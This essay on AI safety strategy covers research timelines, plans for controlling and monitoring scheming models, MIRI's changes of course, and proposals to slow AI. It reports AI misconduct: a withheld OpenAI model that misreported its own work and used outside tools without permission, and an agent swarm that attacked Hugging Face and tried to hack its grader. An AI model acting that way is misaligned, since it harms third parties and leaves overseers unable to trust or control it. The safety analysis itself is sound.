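OpenAI has moved towards conditions that apply throughout a model's development. On September 29, 2026, it proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards. The guidelines are a step towards requiring a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts of the proposal: training models not to cheat, containing them, and monitoring what they do.

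Some of the proposals would work as stop rules. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and would halt further progress at certain levels. A live monitor would alert a staff member and automatically pause a training run before a misbehaving model could do harm. Developers would also keep records that agents can't alter, which would make later investigations easier to trust.

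OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it couldn't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The September guidelines also didn't cover deployment. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that each model needed a safety review before it moved from research to employee use, and another before public release. Those who conduct and oversee these reviews either work for OpenAI or sit on a committee of its foundation's board, so the company still largely evaluates its own safety.

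OpenAI's decision in late September to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a test can change what a company does. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

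OpenAI's decision not to release the model was separate from its pause in training its most capable models, and the company still hopes to build later models from the same base. The decision was costly because Anthropic had a very strong model on the market at the time. But it isn't a clean test of a safety rule, since Sam Altman described it as a fairly ordinary decision about a model that wouldn't have been good for users. A harder test would be whether OpenAI held back a model that customers would love and that failed only a test they would never notice. Outsiders also can't tell how bad the results had to be to block the release, or whether OpenAI had set that threshold beforehand.

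InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Each time a model was about to pass a limit, the company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first limit would focus on whether people could still monitor the model, and the limits could rise as confidence in alignment grew.

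The proposed yardstick is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, used alongside other tests. OpenAI published its models' scores to help establish a common measure. But Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its scores on its private code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

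## How should the time left change the choice of research?

A laboratory can choose goals that fit into a year, but a researcher may have to choose between a one-year project and a twelve-year one without knowing which will finish before powerful AI arrives.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when work on a distant danger does the most good. His reason for waiting was that people can't see far-off problems clearly, which he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that policy or another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

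Some work is worth more if people do it early. Changing the field's direction helps more the sooner it happens, and a skill learned early can be used for longer. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting might well produce a hundred hours of work later. Research whose steps must be done in order also has to begin early, but he was least certain about this reason for starting early. His examples from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead, far less than the 25 years in Soares's example.

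In 2014, Ord recommended spending the next decade mostly on setting a direction, building skills and growing the field, and leaving most research on specific problems until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a danger was real or make the subject academically respectable. Surveys of experts at the time put human-level AI at around 2040 or 2050. That decade ended in 2024, so by his schedule researchers should now be moving towards specific problems, and quickly if human-level AI will arrive in 2028.

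### If nobody knows the date

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added uncertainty about when AI will arrive to Ord's analysis. One more person working on the problem today makes less difference if AI comes late, because many others will have worked on it by then, than if AI comes early, when only people already around can prepare for it.

He assumed that people had very little idea how hard the problem was, and that each doubling of total effort would therefore add about the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 10 researchers to 20 would help as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra researcher would be worth 100 times as much in the smaller field.

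Cotton-Barratt compared work on early AI, arriving within 20 years, with work on later AI, arriving in the 50 years after that:

value of early-AI work / value of later-AI work = (p_E / p_L) × (n_E / n_L) × (r_L / r_E)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how well aimed today's work on it would be, and r is the total effort it will receive before people need a solution. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave him estimates of the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying the medians gives 3.3, so extra work on early AI was worth about three times as much, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

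A second model assumed that work attracts more work, so if someone makes a field 1% larger, it stays 1% larger than it would otherwise have been. That model multiplies the ratio of the probabilities by the ratio of the amounts of past work. The median estimates give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on earlier AI. Cotton-Barratt had built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

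The inputs were too uncertain to support much more than that. In the first model, the ratio is 0.12 if all the lowest estimates are combined and 153 if all the highest are. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither kind of work was thousands of times better than the other, and tentatively suggested that the field should do more about early AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* describes a project in which he planned to estimate such numbers more carefully.

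In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. In an interview with Wiblin that summer, he gave the same median and couldn't rule out such AI arriving within nine months.

Ord wants governments and academics to prepare much more for early AI, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus on it too much and undervalue projects that need five years or more. He once thought there was no time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he forecasts only a 1 in 5 chance that AI arrives within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be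 the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives early.

He adds that the world of 2035 will probably have different leading companies, politicians and AI designs, so a slow project should depend as little as possible on the current ones.

One commenter on *Broad Timelines* agreed with much of this but still thought most people should focus on the possibility that AI arrives early. The commenter gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and expected work aimed at early AI to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late AI would be if it came early.

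### One year, four years or twelve

Suppose three projects start in January 2027. A one-year project builds a test of whether monitors notice an AI sabotaging its own work. A four-year project develops a way for people to supervise research they can't check themselves. A twelve-year project looks for a theory of how trained networks come to have goals. Companies then take two years to fully adopt each result.

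| AI arrives at the end of | One-year test | Four-year method | Twelve-year theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Finished, but only partly in use | Half finished | Two years in |
| 2031 | In use for two years | Finished, but only partly in use | Five years in |
| 2040 | In use for 11 years, if it still suits the models | In use for eight years | In use just in time |

If a reader chooses 2028 as the arrival date, nothing is in full use by then, although a company could probably adopt a simple test in much less than two years. By 2031, the test is ready and the method nearly is. Of the three dates, only 2040 leaves enough time to finish the theory and use it.

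An unfinished project is more useful if its parts work separately. If the team building the test planned to cover 60 kinds of sabotage and finished 30, a company could use those 30. A half-finished supervision method might be useless, or it might show which approaches fail. Two years of theory might produce only a list of clearly stated questions.

Such a list could be more useful than it sounds. In *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir_Nesov argues that people could give even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda to future AI researchers, who might otherwise concentrate on whatever was easiest to understand when they arrived. The recent proof about natural latents supports this for precisely stated questions, but the papers Claude wrote without a score to guide it give reason for caution about vaguer ones. A theorist who expects AI soon should therefore write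 down precise questions in the first year instead of leaving them in private notes.

Ord's calculation for the book can include this. Let q be the chance that AI arrives too early for a project, and u the share of its value that the project keeps if it is unfinished. On average it keeps

1 − q(1 − u)

of its value. Ord's book has q = 0.2 and u = 0, so it keeps 80% and has to be 1.25 times as good as a quick project that is certain to finish. For someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will come too early, a slow project with u = 0 has to be ten times as good. If the unfinished version keeps 30% of the value, the slow project has to be only 2.7 times as good. So the people who most doubt they will finish have the most to gain from making the early parts usable.

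### Plans for AI that comes soon

Some researchers have tried to set out what a company should do if it has only two or three years left. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky published a "nearcast" about how people should handle powerful AI if it arrived soon, in a world that had otherwise changed little. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, followed with *The Checklist* in 2024.

Bowman divided the work into three stages. In the first, people prepare for AI that can do any job a person could do remotely. They need to align it well enough to be useful, build safeguards that hold even if it tries to cause harm, and stop anyone from stealing it. In the second, the AI speeds up the remaining safety research. By the third, AI is far beyond human ability, and Bowman thought that if people hadn't decisively solved the main problems by then, they probably couldn't recover from serious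 mistakes. His checklist leaves most of the work of solving those problems to the second-stage AI.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, thought that neither Bowman's checklist nor Karnofsky's list was enough for such high stakes, although he accepted that neither was meant as a full plan. He imagined a company that was sure it would build AGI by 2027 and would carry out any plan he gave it, as long as the plan delayed it by no more than three months.

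He assumed no breakthroughs in alignment, no major new laws and no change in how companies build AI. Under those conditions he set two minimum goals: nobody should be able to steal the model, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research should not be successfully scheming (secretly working against its developers).

His plan puts the measures he considers essential in one layer:

- Keep models reasoning in words that people can read, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses or multiplies the cost of high-stakes ones by five.
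- Monitor that reasoning and the models' actions in detail.
- Develop "control", meaning safeguards that limit the damage even if a model is scheming and its reasoning reveals nothing.
- Learn much more about when and why models scheme, and build good tests for all of this.
- Protect the models and the company's research secrets.

Hobbhahn put basic research on interpretability and on supervising stronger AI in a second layer of priorities. He wanted it to continue, but he thought that working out the fundamentals first was too risky with so little time. He suggested that researchers might do better to write 100 project proposals for future AI to carry out, though he hadn't thought this through.

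Pachocki reports that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do, which already weakens part of the plan. Hobbhahn allowed for this possibility and would respond by making control the main defence.

Hobbhahn also acknowledged gaps in the plan. It doesn't specify how much risk it would remove or how much a company should spend. It combines safeguards without evidence that they fail in different cases. It also requires a company that won't pause for more than three months to accept much higher running costs. He wanted a safety culture like the strictest military ones, but thought companies probably couldn't achieve it in time. One reader pointed out that he had left governments out almost entirely, and that a plan centred on them would look very different.

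Bowman's checklist had relied on interpretability to provide strong assurances about a model, but his next plan no longer did. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, from 2025, says researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time. It compares its alternative to the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model and examine it with half a dozen or so largely independent methods. If they find a warning sign, they look for its cause, go back to an earlier version of the model, and try again until no warning signs remain.

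Developers who keep trying until a model passes their alignment tests could end up with one that is merely good at passing them. Suppose aligned models always pass and misaligned ones pass 1% of the time. If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, the first model to pass has about an 8% chance of being misaligned. If each attempt has only a 1% chance, that figure rises to about 50% with the same tests. A long run of failed attempts would suggest that the chance of producing an aligned model is low, so the developers should trust an eventual pass less.

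Anthropic also expects the method to stop working on AI that is much better than people at reasoning. The plan then relies on earlier AI having sped up safety research, as do Bowman's checklist and Hobbhahn's post. None of the three shows how people would know whether that research was right.

### The case for work that takes decades

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that any existing idea would align an AGI, and he expects everyone to die if AGI comes within five years. He concludes that most alignment researchers should be open to ideas that would only help in about twenty years. He thinks people who can't help in the next five years shouldn't spend them distressed about it, and could work on something that will matter in twenty or fifty years.

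He also thinks AGI may well take that long, because it probably needs more big ideas about intelligence, and these come from a small number of original thinkers building on one another's work. The computing power used for AI has been growing much faster than it did for most of the field's history, but he thinks the number of these thinkers has grown only modestly. He says he has almost no idea how many big ideas are still missing.

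The weakest part of Benson-Tilsen's argument is the assumption that the situation is hopeless if AI arrives early. If work done now could lower the risk from AI in 2030 by even a few percentage points, an early arrival would be worth planning for. The argument also depends on a decent chance that AI takes decades, and the AI Futures Project's November forecast gives that a lower probability than its earlier forecasts did.

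Steven Byrnes has spent years on a project of this kind. He thinks the core of human intelligence is one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He expects that somebody will eventually copy or reinvent it, and that the result will be more powerful than today's language models. The people who build it will have to write a reward function, the rule that defines which outcomes count as good for a learning system. Byrnes wants them to be able to find a safe one in the published literature.

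He gives two reasons for working on this in *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025. The diplomatic one is that nobody knows what form AGI will take, so different researchers should prepare for different forms, and very few are preparing for this one. The other is that he expects language models to stop improving before they reach AGI. He acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet and joked that it would any day now. The diplomatic reason holds even if he is wrong about language models.

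In 2024 he made quick progress on how the brain produces compassion and the wish to follow social rules. He spent 2025 applying this to alignment, which he found slow and difficult. He has two sketches of a solution, and he says both have severe problems but he has no better idea. One would give the AI particular desires, such as wanting to obey the law, but he doesn't know whether these would last as it kept learning and forming new concepts. The other would build something like human social instincts into the AI's reward function. His biggest worry there is that such instincts may work well only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives among others of roughly equal power.

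His goal for 2026, as for 2025, is to solve the technical problem or show that it has no solution, or at least to make progress towards either. By the end of 2025 he could say he was in "a noticeably different part of the mud". Outsiders can't easily measure that, but he named the objection that worries him most in each sketch and the two questions he would take up next, so people can check whether he answers them. He also kept a list of what he learned during the year, partly to keep his spirits up.

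Byrnes explained that alignment was so much slower than neuroscience because neuroscientists already have a lot of experimental evidence and know their questions have answers, since brains exist. He has neither advantage when he works on a kind of AI that nobody has built.

### Does a portfolio settle the dispute?

Ord, Cotton-Barratt and Byrnes all suggest some version of a compromise in which different people prepare for different AI arrival dates. It seems that people then wouldn't have to agree on when AI will come.

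Cotton-Barratt's assumption about doubling shows what this would involve. Suppose N researchers divide themselves between early and later AI, both cases matter equally, and future researchers will add F more people's worth of effort to later AI. If early AI has probability p, the best number x to have working on it is the one that maximises

p ln(x) + (1 − p) ln(N + F − x), which gives x = p(N + F), up to a maximum of N.

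If there are 100 researchers and a 40% chance of early AI, 40 of them should work on the early case, assuming no future help. If future researchers will add as much effort as all 100 do now, 80 should work on it. With that same future help, all 100 should work on it once the chance of early AI reaches 50%. So a portfolio approach can still leave no one on slow projects, and the right split depends heavily on the forecast.

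The formula assumes that later researchers can make up for lost time, which isn't true of work whose steps must be done in order. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note from Forethought, similarly argues that preparing for AI to come early builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI comes late, but that some long projects would suffer if people put them off.

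Good individual reasoning also doesn't guarantee a good split of effort. If 100 people agree that early AI has a 40% chance and each prepares for the more likely case, nobody prepares for early AI. Benson-Tilsen describes the same failure among funders. Each funds only the few projects at the top of a shared list, so a project that would help in thirty years but not in ten gets no money, even if the list is correct.

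Researchers who share a forecast can still get more done by working on different problems if their skills differ. Suppose an engineer could do 4 units of useful work on early AI or 1 on later AI, and a theorist could do 1 on early AI or 4 on later AI. If both choose early AI, they do 5 units there and none on later AI. If each does what they are good at, they do 4 units on each, which is 1 less on early AI and 4 more on later AI.

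Differences in belief also help get neglected problems covered. Byrnes works on one because he thinks it is the important one, so no coordinator has to send him there. But this works only while people form their own views. If most of them copy a few well-known forecasters, one revised forecast can move a large part of the field at once. The reader who argued for a focus on early AI tries to limit this by publishing probabilities that lean towards a personal view, with little adjustment for other experts' views.

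Projects in the portfolio may also work against each other. Byrnes remarks that practically everyone in the field thinks many of the others are pursuing projects that would make things worse if they succeeded. Diversifying does not reduce risk if the projects undo each other's work.

A portfolio is therefore a good answer to anyone who says that all slow projects should stop, or that all of them are safe choices. But to decide whether to prepare for early or late AI, someone joining the field would also need to know how many people are already preparing for each date. Ord thinks the field leans too far towards early AI, but says he isn't sure because the full range of work is hard to see.

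## What should a missed deadline change?

How much people should change their minds after missing a deadline depends mainly on how likely they were to meet it.

Suppose a researcher thinks an approach is equally likely to be workable or nearly hopeless. A workable approach has a 50% chance of producing the result by the date, while a nearly hopeless one has a 5% chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that the approach is workable after a miss:

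(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 34%

The first number in each product is the researcher's original probability. The other is the chance of a miss, which is 50% for a workable approach and 95% for a nearly hopeless one. If the date was so ambitious that even a workable approach had only a 20% chance of meeting it, the calculation becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%.

The researcher started at 50%, so missing this date has taught them very little.

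| Chance that a workable approach meets the date | Probability of "workable" after a miss | Probability of "workable" after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 80% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

Meeting an ambitious date is still strong evidence, as the last column shows. But a team that sets one ambitious date after another can miss them for years before anyone learns much. Missing three dates in a row, each with a 20% chance of being met, lowers the probability to 37%, a smaller drop than missing a single date with a 50% chance.

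A team's unfinished work can be better evidence than the missed deadline. Suppose a workable approach that misses its date has a 60% chance of having produced a particular partial result by then, and a nearly hopeless one has a 20% chance. Finding that result triples the odds that the approach is workable, raising the probability from 34% to 61%, so the researcher should be more confident than at the start despite the missed deadline.

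Learning from a missed deadline requires odds stated beforehand, because afterwards people can easily remember any date as a long shot. Wentworth at least gave odds in 2021, so people could see him lower them three years later.

Researchers can also have good reason to drop an approach that may well be workable, because it can only help if it is finished before the AI arrives. Say an approach has a 46% chance of being workable but needs 15 more years, and there is a 20% chance that AI takes at least that long to arrive. The approach then has about a 9% chance of helping. A rival that needs only five years, with a 60% chance of having that long, has an 18% chance of helping even if its chance of being workable is 30%.

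### How MIRI changed course

MIRI has the longest record of changing its plans in this way. According to MIRI (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided the assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute was working on alignment instead.

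From 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concentrated on agent foundations, the theory of how an idealised agent would reason and make decisions. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a more engineering-heavy programme, most of which it kept private. Nate Soares was most excited by the attempt to find practical new foundations for an AI that people could align, without depending on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that companies use to train neural networks.

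In December 2019 MIRI thought this work was making steady progress, but the concrete results were disappointing. A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He couldn't tell whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was flawed. He didn't cite a lack of money. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, and donors had given so much that it skipped its winter fundraiser.

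Soares still had some hope in the theory, but he moved on partly because the field works under a deadline. He thought that if a project is going slowly enough, researchers should give it up for something with a real chance of being ready for the first AGI. The example with 9% and 18% uses the same reasoning. But Soares didn't name a year or a rate of progress that would have been fast enough, so outsiders can't check whether the work was too slow.

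MIRI kept some research going. Some people left, some tried to rescue the 2017 programme, and others looked for new ideas. Smaller projects also continued. Scott Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were working on infra-Bayesianism, which covers reasoning when the truth is not among the possibilities considered. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, but MIRI didn't try to expand it.

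By January 2024 MIRI thought it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It made policy and communications its priorities, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It continued its research, but with less hope of succeeding in time unless policy gave it more time. Some of MIRI's staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

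The other half of the explanation is that politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI still considered its policy work very unlikely to save anyone, but every other plan it knew of looked worse. So after a missed deadline, a group can be right to leave a project partly because an alternative has improved. The miss alone doesn't show how bad the project was.

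MIRI's staff disagreed about the change. Lisa Thiergart thought that in the medium to long term MIRI would contribute more through research, particularly on safety standards that regulators could use. Soares and Yudkowsky were more pessimistic than the official position. They believed that people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting technical alignment.

The main outside criticism came from a reader who thought ordinary people might still solve alignment within ten years. The reader estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought light must travel through. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the ideas needed for special relativity but never gave up the old notions of space and time. The reader worried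 that MIRI was similarly attached to its own concepts and was mistaking the failure of those concepts for the failure of the whole subject.

This is a good criticism, and it corresponds to the last of Soares's three reasons. If ten groups fail while relying on the same false assumption, their failures count as closer to one miss than ten in judging an approach that doesn't share it. But the criticism is not evidence that a better set of concepts is within reach. Einstein's success in finding one for physics doesn't show that anybody will find one for alignment in time.

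Another reader feared that if alignment appeared to go well for a few years, MIRI would lose credibility even if the progress was an illusion. A reply from MIRI's side accepted part of this, saying that if MIRI turned out to be wrong about how hard alignment is, people should trust it less on other subjects. That standard is fair, since "this won't be solved in time" is a prediction just as "we will solve this by 2027" is. But it is hard to apply without a date, because each side can cite evidence from a different time. Leike could point to the well-behaved models of late 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2026), a look back at the year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien could point to OpenAI agents that had broken loose and hacked other companies.

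### The plan of 2024, two years on

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts from April, reviews a plan that was influential among safety researchers in mid-2024. The author, who had helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, describes three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly by getting companies to promise in advance to stop if their models became dangerous enough.
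2. Build AI that can do useful research, and align or control it well enough to get that research out of it. The methods only had to work on models that made researchers perhaps two or three times as productive.
3. Use the AI's work to find the technical and political solutions that superintelligence would require.

The plan assumed that people had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment by themselves. Yet the author thinks the least effort went into the third step, and that many people simply hoped to improvise. (A reader objected that this was the plan of the people around Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and that others had deliberately worked on different ones.)

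The first step went worst. The second part of *Have we already lost?* explains that other companies' policies were looser than Anthropic's from the start, and many never mentioned taking a model out of use. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause, and the American government became openly hostile to AI safety. AI also advanced so quickly that the author couldn't rule out almost complete automation of coding by 2028. This pace makes it less likely that any plan that needs time will have enough.

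The ambitious technical research hadn't produced major results either. The author's examples include attempts to fully explain how a network works internally, the Alignment Research Center's programme, and singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn. Not all of these groups started from MIRI's concepts, so their slow progress is some evidence against the hope that MIRI's only problem was its choice of approach.

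The author also worried that Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. If the company is wrong about an important question, or its commercial interests distort its judgement, most of the field could make the same mistake. Readers thought this was exaggerated, especially for policy and forecasting, though one found it plausible for technical work because many worrying behaviours appear only in the largest models.

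The second step had gone better than expected. *Have we already lost?*, which answers its title question with no, reports in its third part that simple, improvised methods had kept working on more capable models than some people had thought possible, and that OpenAI's models still reasoned fairly honestly in writing. Anthropic had also caught up with OpenAI. In 2024 many people doubted that it could, and plans that depended on a careful company having a lead it could use had looked weak.

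One reason for that answer now looks weaker: the author found it reassuring that nobody had seen an AI deliberately try to sabotage a laboratory's processes. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and that the swarm also tried to hack the grader that was scoring it. The swarm wasn't trying to corrupt safety research, but a plan that relies on AI for safety research needs graders that the AI can't hack.

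### Matching the response to the cause

The partly failed plan in the series was informative because its steps failed for different reasons. A single missed date usually needs to be examined by cause too. It can have three main causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause of the miss | What people would expect to see | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The resources didn't arrive | Good progress whenever the team had what it needed | Extend the date, if the resources are now secure and AI is far enough away; otherwise narrow the goal |
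| The problem was harder than thought | Full resources and careful work, but each answer exposed another obstacle | Narrow the goal if part of the result is useful alone; change the method if the obstacle lies in the method |
| AI advanced faster than thought | Research on schedule, but the date when people need it has moved earlier | Narrow the goal to what companies can use now, or try to delay AI |

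A missed deadline reveals very little about an approach when the team lacked the resources it needed, as with the OpenAI team that didn't get its promised chips. Suppose a researcher gave the approach a 50% chance of being workable, and thought that without the chips a workable approach had only a 10% chance of meeting the deadline and an unworkable one had none. Missing the deadline should then lower the researcher's estimate from 50% to about 47%.

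Extending the date is the easiest response and the one most open to abuse. A research deadline is based on a forecast of AI progress, and that forecast doesn't change because the research is late. A team that gives itself two more years should therefore say whether it had two years to spare or now accepts a higher risk of finishing too late.

Narrowing the goal works well when it can be divided into parts. A team that set out to detect most of a model's problems might instead aim to detect only the five most dangerous kinds. The risk is that people keep narrowing the goal until it is achievable but no longer protects anyone.

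In practice the causes are mixed, and a research team would rather blame its budget than its idea, while a funder would rather blame the idea. Bad execution, which was on Soares's list, doesn't fit the table, since the remedy might be to give the same idea to another team. One partial check is to compare a team's progress when it had the resources it needed with its progress when it didn't. If progress was just as slow with full resources, more money is unlikely to help.

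MIRI's two decisions fit the table fairly well. In 2020 it found the problem harder than it had hoped and looked for another method. By 2024 it also thought AI was moving faster, and it shifted to trying to delay AI development.

### Asking for more time

A research team can extend a date or narrow a goal by itself, but it can't delay AI, and a single company can't easily do so either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses game theory to describe the problem. Each company does better by continuing, no matter what its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer everyone to slow down.

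In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the most detailed proposal so far. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a deal between two countries that don't trust each other, designed so that neither could profitably break it. They would take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. From the early 2030s they would let AI advance up to a shared limit, which they would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts.

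Billions of these AIs then work on alignment, though nobody assumes they are trustworthy. They run in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. People first use them to produce AIs that won't fake alignment research, then give those AIs most of the problem. Scott Alexander puts this stage at about ten years, although the scenario's dates leave closer to five between the halt and 2040.

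The plan also has a deadline. Alexander points out that the JCPOA, the nuclear agreement with Iran, barely lasted two years, and that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before collapsing. A country that had hidden the missing 1.5% of chips might also build something decisive with them after a little over ten years. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous AI might eventually need so little equipment that inspectors couldn't find it. The deal therefore gives people a decade or two at most, and if they miss that deadline, they will be racing again with much better technology.

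If Steven Byrnes is right that something more powerful than language models has yet to be invented, the chips are Plan A's weakest point, because an algorithm that needed far fewer of them would make the hidden 1.5% much more dangerous. One reader objected that Plan A assumes American leaders will see AI by 2028 as a race to superintelligence that they can only manage together with China, when most politicians regard AI and China as separate subjects. The reader also asked why a frightened government wouldn't take over the companies.

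On July 28, less than three weeks after Plan A, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked for much less than Plan A. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei, Pachocki, Leike, Olah and Nanda. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that people will choose wisely.

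MIRI had suggested something similar in 2024 as a second-best policy. If governments wouldn't agree to halt AI, they could at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt it later. Even so, Soares thought the letter played down the danger. The letter would use extra time partly for "security measures", which he said would be futile once AI was improving itself in earnest. Zvi agreed with the direction of his criticism but thought the letter needed vaguer wording to get so many signatures. The signatories' colleagues did not all share their concern. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

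In September, Amodei went further and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

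Letting outside evaluators check its work is the only part of the plan that Anthropic can carry out alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, objects that this isn't slowing down. The measures that would slow AI all depend on others. Companies would need an exemption from competition law before they could agree on limits, and Amodei thought a treaty limiting how fast AI may improve itself was at the edge of what is possible.

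Reactions suggested that Amodei was right about the difficulty. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that several rival chief executives supported him, while President Trump refused and China's side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The White House later agreed, however, to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents. Elon Musk backed the call but thought that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new abilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would do little for alignment, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test inside OpenAI, and an AI could build its successor without being released to the public.

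A slowdown also takes time to prepare. Alexander expects the technology for monitoring data centres to take one to two years to get ready. If work on it began in January 2027, inspectors could start using it between early 2028 and early 2029, which may be after the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher that the AI Futures Project expects in 2027. The best argument for the employees' letter is therefore that even people who don't want to slow down yet have to decide now whether to make a later slowdown possible.

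### What would the extra time have to produce?

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody would have known how to use the time. The models of that period couldn't really deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology on bacteria. He considers current models far more useful to study, and believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

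A year is probably worth more now than it was in 2023, but that doesn't make one year enough. On Dearnaley's lower estimate, the field will be about 25% of the way to a solution in five years, and two more years at the same rate of growth would bring it to 36%. If the work includes steps that must be done in order and take 25 years in total, two extra years hardly matter. An extra year or two is decisive only if very little work remains, or if AI can do most of it and people can check what it did.

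Plan A relies much more on AI labour. Alexander imagines tens of billions of researcher-years, at least several hundred thousand times all the effort Dearnaley counted up to 2026. If even that much work failed, the reason would presumably be that some of the work can't be hurried, or that people can't tell good research from bad.

Amodei's plans for the time gained by a delay are fairly general. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists better operations, alignment, interpretability, and more testing. These are areas of work, and a company could spend two years on all of them without anyone being able to say whether the delay had succeeded. Amodei's (2026) follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.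 The law would also need a rule for when to raise those limits.

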